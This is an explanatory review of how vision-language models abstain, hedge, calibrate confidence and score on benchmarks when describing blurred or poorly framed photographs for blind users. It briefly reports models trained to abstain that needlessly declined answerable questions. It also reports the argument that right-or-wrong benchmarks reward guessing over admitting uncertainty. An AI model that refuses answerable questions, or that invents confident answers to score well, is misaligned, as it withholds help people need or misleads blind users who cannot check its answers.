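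Training penalises the model for choosing the wrong token, or for choosing the right one by too small a margin. It also penalises the model when its explanation and reply would be just as likely after the opposite choice. Without this second penalty, the model could choose the token U and then answer anyway.

The training set has 1,226 questions. On the separate test set, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly decided whether to answer or abstain 56.7% of the time without Rep2Act and 86.3% with it. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 59.3% to 88.7%. The smaller model's published scores imply that with Rep2Act it declined about 14% of answerable questions, while the open models without this training declined almost none.

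He and Chen report no excessive refusal, since accuracy on three standard tests fell by at most 0.64 percentage points. If the smaller model had also declined 14% of those questions, its scores would have fallen much further. The needless abstentions therefore seem to occur mainly on difficult questions like those in the training set, where a missing detail is easy to confuse with a small one. Many questions about labels are like this.

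The gains also transferred poorly. On two outside benchmarks of unanswerable questions, the smaller model's share of correct decisions rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% on one and from 50.6% to 55.4% on the other. To make the method work on photographs from blind users, a developer would probably need to train on such photographs.

A model can correctly abstain but give the wrong reason. He and Chen also tested a method that opens a reply with a fixed sentence declaring the question unanswerable and lets an untrained model continue. It made the right decision 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had correct content, fewer than the original model's 30.0%. A user whose label is out of focus might hear that the box is facing the wrong way, and turning it would make the next photo worse.

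Training can also reduce accuracy. One variant in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* abstained on questions with an image 3.9 percentage points more often than the original model, and its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 5.9 points.

### Leaving gaps for unreadable characters

When a document is damaged, a model can mark individual characters as unreadable without rejecting the whole question. Ordinary text-recognition tests don't necessarily encourage this. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, points out that many benchmarks consist mostly of clean, modern pages. A model can score well on them partly by relying on common language patterns, but doing so leads it to invent text when the page is badly damaged.

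He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to put spaces in place of unrecognisable characters when it copies text from a document. They blurred or covered characters in pictures of receipts, identity cards and other documents, and labelled each character. The model should first list the damaged characters that a person could still recognise, then copy them along with the clear ones.

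The training started with worked examples that included written reasoning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several replies to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward combines separate scores for clear characters, damaged characters and the final text. Each score is based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the correct one:

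similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

Suppose a label reads "peaches" but the "c" and "h" are unrecognisable, so the correct output is "pea", two spaces and "es". This output scores 1. A model that fills in "peaches" makes two errors in seven characters and scores 0.71, while one that outputs seven spaces scores 0.29. The reward penalises unnecessary gaps as well as invented letters.

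The trained model averaged 58.05 out of 100 on the team's 400 test questions, against 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.21 for GPT-4o. The worked examples alone brought its average to 52.20. When the researchers rewarded only clear characters, the model scored 44.15 on damaged characters instead of 61.34. The original model scored about 180 on each of three ordinary text-recognition tests, and the trained model stayed within two points of those scores.

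The size of the improvement over the original model is unclear, because the original's published scores on the damaged documents are identical to those of a version with 72 billion parameters, which looks like a copying error. He et al. also don't report how often the trained model left a gap where a character was readable. The trained model's score for clear characters was more than twice GPT-4o's, so its lead can't have come from leaving gaps everywhere. But the damage was artificial, and some of the training and test documents came from the same collection of receipts.

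A blind user also needs to hear where letters are missing. A screen reader could skip the spaces in "pea  es", so an assistant would need to say that two letters are unreadable.

### Training the stated confidence

Another approach trains a model to state more accurate confidence. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then reason about the question and rate its confidence in the reasoning. Software combines the two ratings into one:

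c = 2 × c_visual × c_reasoning / (c_visual + c_reasoning)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower rating. If a model rates its reading of a label at 0.3 and its reasoning at 0.9, the result is 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.6.

During training, a correct answer earns one point, and the penalty is the squared difference between c and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.81 points, and one with 0.3 costs 0.09. The visual rating needs its own target, because nobody has checked the model's descriptions. The researchers hide a random 80% of the image's patches and measure how far the model's word probabilities change:

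S = log(D) − log(H)

D is the size of the change, and H is the entropy of the words in the description. S is high when the description depends on the image and the model's word choices have low entropy. On an unreadable photograph, hiding most of the picture should change little, so S should be low. This is only an expectation, because the thirteen test sets are mostly mathematics and reasoning problems, and none focuses on poor photographs.

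For Qwen3-VL-4B, the average expected calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and the AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%, which alone makes an overconfident model better calibrated. If nearly all of the original error was overconfidence, the extra accuracy would account for about two-thirds of the improvement in calibration. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the confidence itself improved. Because the method changes the model's confidence and doesn't make it abstain, how often it abstains needlessly depends on the threshold a developer sets afterwards.

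Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, questioned what the improved numbers are based on. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and compared its confidence before and after. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's confidence barely changed in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original. Confidence also didn't fall consistently when the model's reasoning contained phrases such as "let me recheck".

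This is a serious objection to treating the visual rating as a judgment of the description. It doesn't prove that the rating ignores the image, because the image was still available when the researchers swapped the text. A better test here would keep the description and blur the image. Yang and colleagues also mention a method by Du and colleagues that trains confidence on pairs of original and noisy images, which is closer to the problem of poor images.

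### Whether "likely" and "possibly" have stable meanings

Even a good confidence score helps a user only if the assistant can express it. The main studies of how models choose hedging words used questions without images, so their results apply only indirectly to photographs.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses each hedge at a consistent level of confidence. They estimated the model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again K times and counting how many of the new replies contradicted it:

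confidence(s) = 1 − (number of contradicting replies / K)

They then averaged this value over all the sentences containing a given hedge. If "probably" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its average is 0.70. The model doesn't have to use a hedge the way people do. A model that consistently used "possibly" when its confidence was near 0.9 would pass.

The researchers applied seven such measures to 13 models and 11 datasets. The table shows three of the measures for five models. The first two columns give the average difference between a hedge's value and the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge. The last two show how consistently a model ranks its hedges across datasets, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation between the orders.

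| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Consistency of ranking | Consistency without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The ranking looks consistent when the researchers include sentences with no hedge, but becomes much less consistent for four of these models when they remove those sentences. These four models distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but the order of "likely" and "possibly" can change from one kind of question to another, and the values of different hedges are close together. A user of such a model should give more weight to whether it hedges than to which hedge it uses.

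### Choosing hedges with a fixed scale

Developers can also start from how people interpret hedges. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected sentences with varying degrees of doubt and had workers rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that converts a sentence into a confidence score. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

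The test sentences were easier than everyday language, because the researchers discarded ratings far from the average and kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings. This left 1,622 of 10,000 sentences. The researchers acknowledge that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence.

Measured with this program, ordinary replies from most models contained little useful hedging. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC of GPT-5's wording was 0.50. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised GPT-5's score only to 0.53, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.62 to 0.82.

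They then trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being told to. The model answered each of 200 questions ten times, and software converted the spread of the answers' meanings into one of five confidence levels. Larger models wrote sentences expressing that level of confidence, which Qwen3-8B was then trained to produce. The AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions.

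Hedging words did better in a broader comparison. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Hedged wording, scored by another AI model, was better calibrated than stated numbers or token probabilities and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the advantage for small models was accidental, because the scoring model marked replies that ignored the instructions as uncertain, and many of those were wrong. The result is compatible with Liu and Cohan's, because wording can separate right from wrong answers even if a model only distinguishes between hedging and not hedging.

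A developer could repeat Liu and Cohan's check with photographs by comparing the value of "probably" on sharp and blurred labels. The developer would need to repeat each question with noisy copies of the picture, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time to an unchanged one. If the word's value varied too much, software could choose the hedge from a fixed scale, for example "probably" for confidence scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The wording would then be consistent, but a model with a confidence of 0.9 in a wrong answer about a dark photograph would still give that answer without a hedge.

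## Choosing between a guess, a partial answer, a new photograph and no answer

A fixed scale can turn a confidence score of 0.7 into "probably", but whether an answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth giving depends on what the user will do with it. If the assistant says a can holds peaches and it actually holds pears, a user who wants fruit for a dessert loses little, but a user who is allergic to pears could end up in hospital.

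### How probable a guess has to be

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and an abstention is worth 0. The cost c measures the harm of a wrong answer in units of the benefit of a correct one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value (the average over many such cases) is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

The assistant should answer if this is greater than 0, the value of abstaining. Rearranging gives p × (1 + c) > c, so the condition is:

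p > c / (1 + c)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the requirement rises.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which fruit is this, for a dessert? | 0.2 | 17% |
| Which of two shirts is the blue one, for an interview? | 1 | 50% |
| Which fruit is this, for someone with an allergy? | 9 | 90% |
| What dose is on this medicine label? | 99 | 99% |

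The rule depends on the true probability of being right, and a model's stated confidence can be far from it. In Ferdous's test with very dark photographs, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was well over 80%, but its accuracy was 22%. A developer who used the stated confidence in the rule would let the model answer questions where an error loses four times what a correct answer gains. At 22% accuracy, the model should answer only if c is below about 0.28.

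The value of an abstention also varies. A user who can easily ask a sighted relative gets something from "I can't answer that", because the question then goes to someone more reliable. If that help is worth a, the condition becomes:

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With c at 0.2 and a at 0.5, the probability needed to justify a guess rises from 17% to 58%. But users may not want to ask another person. Of the 86 BLV people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed, 48 said they would usually or almost always use only AI to describe products when personal privacy mattered most, and many worried about embarrassment. For a question about a pregnancy test, a stranger's help may be worth very little to the user, which lowers the probability needed.

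### A worked example with a blurred can

Suppose an assistant has a blurred photograph of a can. It estimates a probability of 0.55 that the can holds peaches, 0.44 that it holds pears and 0.01 that it holds something other than fruit. It could say "peaches", say "canned fruit", ask for a new photograph or give no answer.

A correct answer of "canned fruit" is worth 0.3, since it leaves out the kind of fruit. Taking a new photograph subtracts 0.55 for the user's time and effort, and lets the assistant name the contents with 98% accuracy. These numbers are also invented. The table gives the expected value of each reply.

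| Reply | Expected value | At c = 0.2 | At c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canned peaches" | 0.55 − 0.45c | **0.46** | −3.50 |
| "Canned fruit" | 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01c | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| New photograph | 0.98 − 0.02c − 0.55 | 0.43 | **0.25** |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact guess is the best reply when the penalty for an error is small, even though it is wrong 45% of the time. When the penalty is 9, the guess is by far the worst reply, and asking for a new photograph is slightly better than answering "canned fruit".

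The guess is best until c reaches about 0.28. A new photograph is then best until c reaches about 13. From there to about 30, the partial answer "canned fruit" is best, because it is wrong only 1% of the time, while the answer after a new photograph is wrong 2% of the time. Giving no answer is best only above that, because this picture, unlike a completely black one, supports a nearly certain partial answer.

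The value of 0.25 for a new photograph assumes that the second attempt works. Suppose it works only with probability s, and that otherwise the assistant falls back on "canned fruit". At c = 9, the expected value of asking is:

−0.55 + 0.80 × s + 0.21 × (1 − s)

This exceeds 0.21, the value of saying "canned fruit" straight away, only if s is above about 93%. If clear instructions halved the effort of retaking the picture, a success rate of just under 50% would be enough. Whether an assistant should ask for a new photograph can therefore depend on how well it explains what to change.

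### Why "peaches or pears" can be the best reply

An assistant often doesn't know how harmful an error would be. The same blurred photograph of a can might come from a cook with no allergies or from someone who can't eat peaches.

The reply "This is canned peaches or pears, slightly more likely peaches" is the only one that gives both users their best result in the table. The cook can assume peaches, for an expected value of 0.46, and the person who loses 9 from an error can take another photograph, for an expected value of 0.25. The comparison ignores the extra second it takes to hear the second fruit, and it assumes that the user knows a new photograph might help.

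Naming both fruits also helps when one error is much worse than the other, a difference that a single value of c ignores. For the household with the peach allergy, a tool called canned pears "peaches". That mistake alone would only have kept a safe can on the shelf, but calling canned peaches "pears" would be dangerous. "Peaches or pears" tells the household that the allergen may be present, which is reason enough to check the can before opening it.

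Longer lists become less useful, because each possibility takes probability away from the others. If a reply lists n equally likely items, each has a probability of 1/n, and acting on one of them is worthwhile only if:

n < 1 + 1/c

The cook's c is 0.2, so the limit is six. Picking one of six equally likely fruits has an expected value of 0, the same as leaving the can alone. At c = 9, the limit is 1.1, so the user can't safely pick from even two equally likely items.

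A long list can still help by ruling things out. A list of eight possible soups, none containing shellfish, may be enough for someone with a shellfish allergy. But the chance that the true soup is missing from the list must be very small, below 1% if c is 99. Listing nearly every fruit sold in cans adds almost nothing to the answer "canned fruit".

A longer reply also means a longer wait before a Be My AI user hears anything. The assistant writes its replies word by word but delivers each one all at once, to suit screen readers, according to *Using Be My AI*, a Be My Eyes help page.

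### What another photograph costs the user

The survey by Garg and colleagues gives some idea of the effort that the figure of 0.55 represents. Of the 86 respondents, 24 typically needed a minute at most to get the information they wanted with the tool they used most, 41 needed two to four minutes, and 17 needed five to nine. Only 20 usually managed with a single photograph, and nine needed more than four photographs.

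The effort also varies between people. Some respondents had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone steady. Others had trouble turning the camera to a particular angle, or had to control their breathing to avoid blur. For them, complying with a request for a clearer picture may take more effort than the answer is worth.

Respondents also rated how well their tools helped them recognise each flaw and how much each flaw harmed the description. Both scales ran from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent).

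| Flaw | Harm to the description | Help from the tool in recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand position | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

Distance stands out because respondents considered it almost as harmful as blur but got much less help with it from their tools. These ratings are perceptions, and a person who can't see the photograph may not know which flaw spoiled it. But the ratings fit the written comments, including one from a respondent who found Be My AI's warnings useful but "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue".

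The respondents probably have less difficulty than BLV people in general. Garg and colleagues recruited through their own mailing lists and those of two American organisations for blind people. All the respondents already used AI to describe images, and more than 80% had at least a bachelor's degree.

### Medicine labels

Medicine is the clearest case of a high c, yet 39 of the 86 respondents said they would usually or almost always rely on AI to read a medicine label. Fewer said the same of checking for allergens (32) or an expiry date (23). Be My Eyes tells users not to use Be My AI for medicines, dosages or other safety questions.

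The respondents did recognise the risk in general. When safety mattered most, 46 of them leaned towards human help. The survey doesn't establish why so many make an exception for medicine labels, but plausible reasons are convenience and privacy, since a label can reveal a diagnosis.

Some respondents had received wrong answers. One person's tool had given "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet. Another became suspicious because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. A third heard the name of a medicine they knew they had never had. Each caught the error because they already knew roughly what to expect, so someone with a first prescription could not check an answer this way.

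Only 46% of 265 VizWiz pictures of medicine packaging were legible in an earlier analysis by Davis and colleagues, cited by Garg and colleagues. At c = 99, an assistant would need to be 99% sure before it read out a dose, and it should refuse to guess when the label is illegible. A general warning on a help page doesn't replace that refusal, because many users read medicine labels with AI despite the warnings. Some respondents had switched to ScripTalk, which identifies medicines from a radio tag rather than a photograph.

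### Telling users how to move the camera

A useful request for a new photograph has to specify what is missing and how to bring it into view. If the label on a can runs off the left edge of the picture, the user can move the phone left or the can right. "Move it left" could refer to either the phone or the can, so a user might move the can left and make the picture worse.

*Right this way* (2024) tested whether vision-language models could give such directions, using a benchmark of photographs for which the model had to decide whether the camera needed to move and, if so, which of four ways. Without training on the task, none of the models reliably recognised when a new view was needed. LLaVA-1.5, in two sizes, and InstructBLIP tended not to predict that the camera had to move, so they seldom gave a direction. These models are now old, so the result doesn't show how well current assistants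 would do.

The same study found that users often needed to take another photograph and then asked a different question. Without continuous guidance, the user and the assistant could lose track of the original question. An assistant that asks to see the back of a packet therefore needs to check the new photograph for the expiry date the user wanted, and shouldn't give a fresh description of the whole packet.

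General advice on retaking a photograph can seem helpful without addressing what is wrong with it. *VIAssist* (2024) gave GPT-4V a photograph showing only part of a sign with Chinese characters and asked for advice on retaking it. The model replied that the sign appeared to be complete and gave general tips, such as how to keep the sign from looking skewed. A blind user would not have learned which part of the sign was outside the frame. To train a model for such cases, the researchers collected 300 examples, each with a photograph, a question and a human-written response. They distinguished photographs in which the target was entirely out of the picture, partly cut off or at the wrong distance, because each problem calls for different advice.

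Directions can also go wrong because the model and the user have different points of view. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), researchers told models to give clock-face directions between 9 and 3 o'clock, which covers everything in front of the user. The models sometimes answered "8 o'clock", which would be behind the user's left shoulder. That was the object's position on the flat image, but from where the user stood, the object was at 10 o'clock. The researchers suspect that the models learned from captions that describe where things are within a picture. An assistant that confuses the two viewpoints could also misdirect a camera, though this test covered guidance through a scene, not the framing of a label.

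Feedback while the user is aiming the camera would prevent some failed attempts, and several of Garg and colleagues' respondents asked for it. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or a barcode into view. Of the 41 people who commented on the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or mixed. One compared the process to "a game of hot and cold". Others complained that the app pushed them to fit the whole object into the frame when they wanted only a small part of it. Feedback that is not based on the user's question can thus make the photograph less useful, for instance by leading the user to move the phone so far back that small print becomes illegible.

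Garg and colleagues recommend warning users about the lighting before they take a photograph, guiding them on angle and position while they take it, and explaining any remaining flaw afterwards. They also argue that developers should improve the models first, so that the work of taking good pictures doesn't fall on disabled users. Software can fix some problems without a new photograph, such as by turning a sideways picture upright or enlarging a small label in the original file, with almost no effort from the user.

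Rejecting poor pictures caused trouble even for trained staff with specialised cameras. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. To avoid wrong diagnoses, the system refused to grade pictures below a set quality. It rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in the first six months, partly because some clinics had poor lighting. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected pictures they considered readable, and a rejection could mean that a patient had to travel to a specialist. A strict threshold was defensible because missed eye disease can lead to blindness, but the developers had set it without considering the patient's journey.

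### Partial abstention

"Canned fruit" is a partial answer that leaves out one uncertain detail. Garg and colleagues propose a general version called partial abstention, in which the model keeps the consistent parts of a description and abstains only on the inconsistent ones. Many of the captions they had marked as incorrect contained correct details. Llama's caption for the can of kidney beans, for example, gave the correct brand but said the can held tomato soup, so discarding the whole caption would also discard the brand.

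They haven't built or tested such a system. They suggest starting from methods in which a model evaluates its own outputs and its uncertainty before replying. These methods have done well on short questions, but an open description contains many claims that can each be right or wrong. Garg and colleagues are wary of methods that try to correct a caption, because a correction can add new errors, while leaving out a doubtful detail can't.

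The cost rule extends to separate details. If a correct detail is worth v and a wrong one costs c, the assistant should include it when:

p > c / (v + c)

The next table applies this to an invented photograph of a can, using the three kinds of detail that Garg and colleagues labelled in their experiment.

| Detail | Probability of being right | Value (v) | Cost (c) | Probability needed | Decision |
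|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: beans | 95% | 0.5 | 2 | 80% | Include |
| Brand: Great Value | 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | Include with a hedge |
| Variety: no added salt | 70% | 0.4 | 3 | 88% | Leave out |

The assistant is more confident about the salt than about the brand, but it includes the brand and leaves out the salt because a mistake about salt could harm someone on a restricted diet. It could reply, "This is a can of beans, probably Great Value. I can't tell whether it has added salt." The calculation is simplified because it treats the details as independent, when in fact if the product is wrong, the variety is probably wrong too.

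That reply needs its second sentence. A description that left out the salt without saying so would be accurate but incomplete, which is the problem respondents met most often. If the gap is stated, the user can decide whether to take another photograph or ask someone, which is the benefit Garg and colleagues expect from partial abstention.

A partial answer is also worth little if it repeats what the user already knows. One respondent wanted to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones, but the tool identified it only as a package of meat. Another wanted the colour name of a lipstick and got every other detail on the label. The value of 0.3 for "canned fruit" would fall to almost zero for someone who keeps only fruit on that shelf.

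A detail can be wrong even when most captions agree on it. A system that kept all such details would have called the cropped box of Sprite Zero "Pepsi Zero". Partial abstention should therefore work best when the model's errors vary, as with the kidney beans, and worst when a familiar design leads the model to the same wrong answer every time.

The same limit applies to another of their suggestions, which is meant to save users from taking a new photograph. Software would fill in the missing part of a badly framed picture in several ways, and the model would caption each version. If the captions disagreed about the brand, the assistant could leave it out. But the software fills the gap with what such packages usually look like, so the captions could agree because of the same expectation that misled the models.

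### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Be My Eyes publish

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. This is close to the reasoning behind "peaches or pears".

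The new version also has a subsection on considering context carefully. According to Newsroom America, it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. An assistant can learn c in the cost rule from this context. If it remembers that a user mentioned a peach allergy last week, it has good reason to require more evidence before naming a fruit.

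The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* already listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from errors. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The Model Spec is a target, as OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), so it isn't evidence that a model will admit when a label is illegible. A general commitment to honesty doesn't determine which reply to choose either, since "probably peaches", "canned fruit" and "please take another photograph" can all be honest. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of the new version as a whole in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, arguing that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

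Caveats also make a conversation less smooth. In its March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI says the model produces fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats, and less "overly declarative phrasing". Removing an empty warning from a reply about a sharp photograph helps the user, but it is difficult to do this while keeping the warning for blurred photographs. OpenAI doesn't report in these notes whether the change affected answers about poor images.

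In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. Its advice on unclear images is for the people who send them. In its developer guide, Anthropic recommends pictures that aren't too blurry or pixelated and have legible text, and warns against cropping out important context to enlarge the text. If an interpretation seems wrong, it suggests first checking that the image is clear and the right way up. On its consumer help page, it advises against small or low-resolution pictures and recommends at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

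The developer guide also tells readers to verify Claude's interpretations carefully, especially when the stakes are high, and not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision. A sighted developer can check an interpretation by looking at the picture, but a blind user usually can't, so an app for blind people needs another way to check it.

Be My Eyes gives the most specific account of what happens after a poor photograph. Be My AI asks for another picture if the first is out of focus or off-centre, or if it can't get the information the user needs. Users can also ask questions such as "is this picture out of focus?" The app turns on the flash in low light. If the picture is still too poor, it may suggest calling a human volunteer, though only on iPhones, according to the help page. Under the cost rule, having a volunteer available raises the value of abstaining.

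The help page states that the app makes these requests but gives no figures for how often. Be My Eyes also says that it sends the photographs to OpenAI, whose models produce the descriptions. Unless the app checks image quality separately, it can ask for a new photograph only when the model detects a problem. If the model fluently names a product from a blurred label, the app has no reason to ask for another photograph.

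## How benchmarks score hedges, partial answers and abstentions

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. If the rule gives no credit for reporting that a label is unreadable, a model that reports it will score no better, and often worse, than one that invents an answer.

The table shows how five scoring methods treat three models' replies to the blurred photograph of canned pears. The first reply is "These are canned peaches", with a stated confidence of 95%. The second is "These are probably canned pears", with a stated confidence of 60%. The third is "I can't tell what is in the can."

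| Scoring method | "Canned peaches" | "Probably canned pears" | "I can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective reliability, penalty of 10 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Abstention F1, if the photograph counts as answerable | No error | No error | Error |
| Abstention F1, if it counts as unanswerable | Error | Error | Correct |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.90 | 0.16 | No score |
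| Word overlap with "pears" | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The correct guess ranks first in four of the six rows. Right-or-wrong grading scores the false answer and the abstention equally, but effective reliability scores the false answer far lower. If the photograph counts as unanswerable, abstention F1 treats both the correct guess and the false answer as errors. No method gives credit for the word "probably", and only the Brier score uses the stated confidence.

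### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while an abstention scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule helps keep models overconfident. In their example, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an admission of uncertainty may still score lower than a fair reply with invented details.

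The mathematical part of the argument holds for any test with this rule, including tests that use photographs. The claim that such tests teach models to guess also depends on developers training and selecting models for high scores, and the paper has no experiment that isolates this effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but don't separate their effects empirically.

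*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving language models a moderate reward in training for saying "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes it plausible that rewarding models for answering instead encourages guessing, though the experiment didn't test the effect of existing benchmarks.

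Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. An unreadable expiry date poses a similar problem. Developers could later train the model to admit that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading gives them little reason to.

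### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a required probability of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This reverses the penalty rule for guessing, since the benchmark chooses the required probability and derives the penalty from it.

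Earlier tests had also penalised errors, usually without telling the model how much. A model that often abstains then outscores one that guesses only if the hidden penalty is high enough. With a stated target, one model can do best at every target level by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to established benchmarks, because a few extra tests for false statements would have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing.

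The paper acknowledges that three outcomes (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") are still too few. The scheme doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, and it has no category for hedges, omitted details or questions back to the user.

### Coverage, risk and effective reliability

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, measured how many questions a model can answer while keeping its errors rare. They use two figures:

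coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = average error on the questions answered

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of those 60 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. The reply "canned peaches", counted as an error, raises both figures. An abstention lowers coverage and leaves risk unchanged, so the two figures alone don't show which reply is better.

The most accurate model tested, CLIP-ViL, answered 70% of ordinary image questions correctly. When it abstained whenever its top answer's probability was too low, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions while keeping the error rate on those it answered at 1%. Adding a small network trained to predict whether each answer was right raised that share to 15.7%. Perfect selection of which questions to answer would have raised it to 65.7%.

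These models are now old, but the trade-off persists. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a test with 300 questions about videos. At 98.7% coverage (the share of questions answered), the risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) was 23.6%. A stricter threshold cut coverage to 63.7% and risk to 9.4%. The strictest setting listed cut coverage to 17.3% and risk to 1.9%, but that risk is based on one error in 52 answers, so the true risk is uncertain.

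To get a single number, Whitehead and colleagues defined effective reliability. Each question earns:

- the accuracy of the answer, if the model answers and the accuracy is above 0
- −c, if the model answers and the accuracy is 0
- 0, if the model abstains

The score is the average over all questions. The table gives CLIP-ViL's results multiplied by 100, first when it answered every question and then with the additional network.

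| Penalty (c) | Always answering | With selection | Questions answered with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79% |
| 10 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 40% |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11% |

Accuracy in this formula can be partial. Ten people have answered each question, and the model's answer earns 0.3 if it matches one person's answer, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. If one of the ten also guessed "peaches" for the can of pears, the false answer would earn 0.3 instead of losing c. Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand the answers that had been penalized 100 points and found that most were wrong. Correcting the unfair penalties changed the scores slightly but not the ranking of the methods.

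### Rankings on photographs from blind users

*Lost in Contrast* applies effective reliability to 512 VizWiz questions, of which 166 are unanswerable. It also introduces decision utility, which gives an answer its usual accuracy score and an abstention on an unanswerable question a full point. Wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions earn 0.

The table shows scores for three open models, each tested with an ordinary prompt and with IP-M3ID, one of the paper's methods. IP-M3ID adds an instruction to abstain when necessary. It also favours words that the image makes more likely when the model's confidence in the next word is low. Effective reliability uses a penalty of 1, and all scores have a maximum of 100.

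| Model | Method | Answer score | Abstention recall | Effective reliability | Decision utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary | 37.5 | 16% | −6.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | IP-M3ID | 27.6 | 78% | 5.0 | 52.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Ordinary | 29.2 | 11% | −28.6 | 32.7 |
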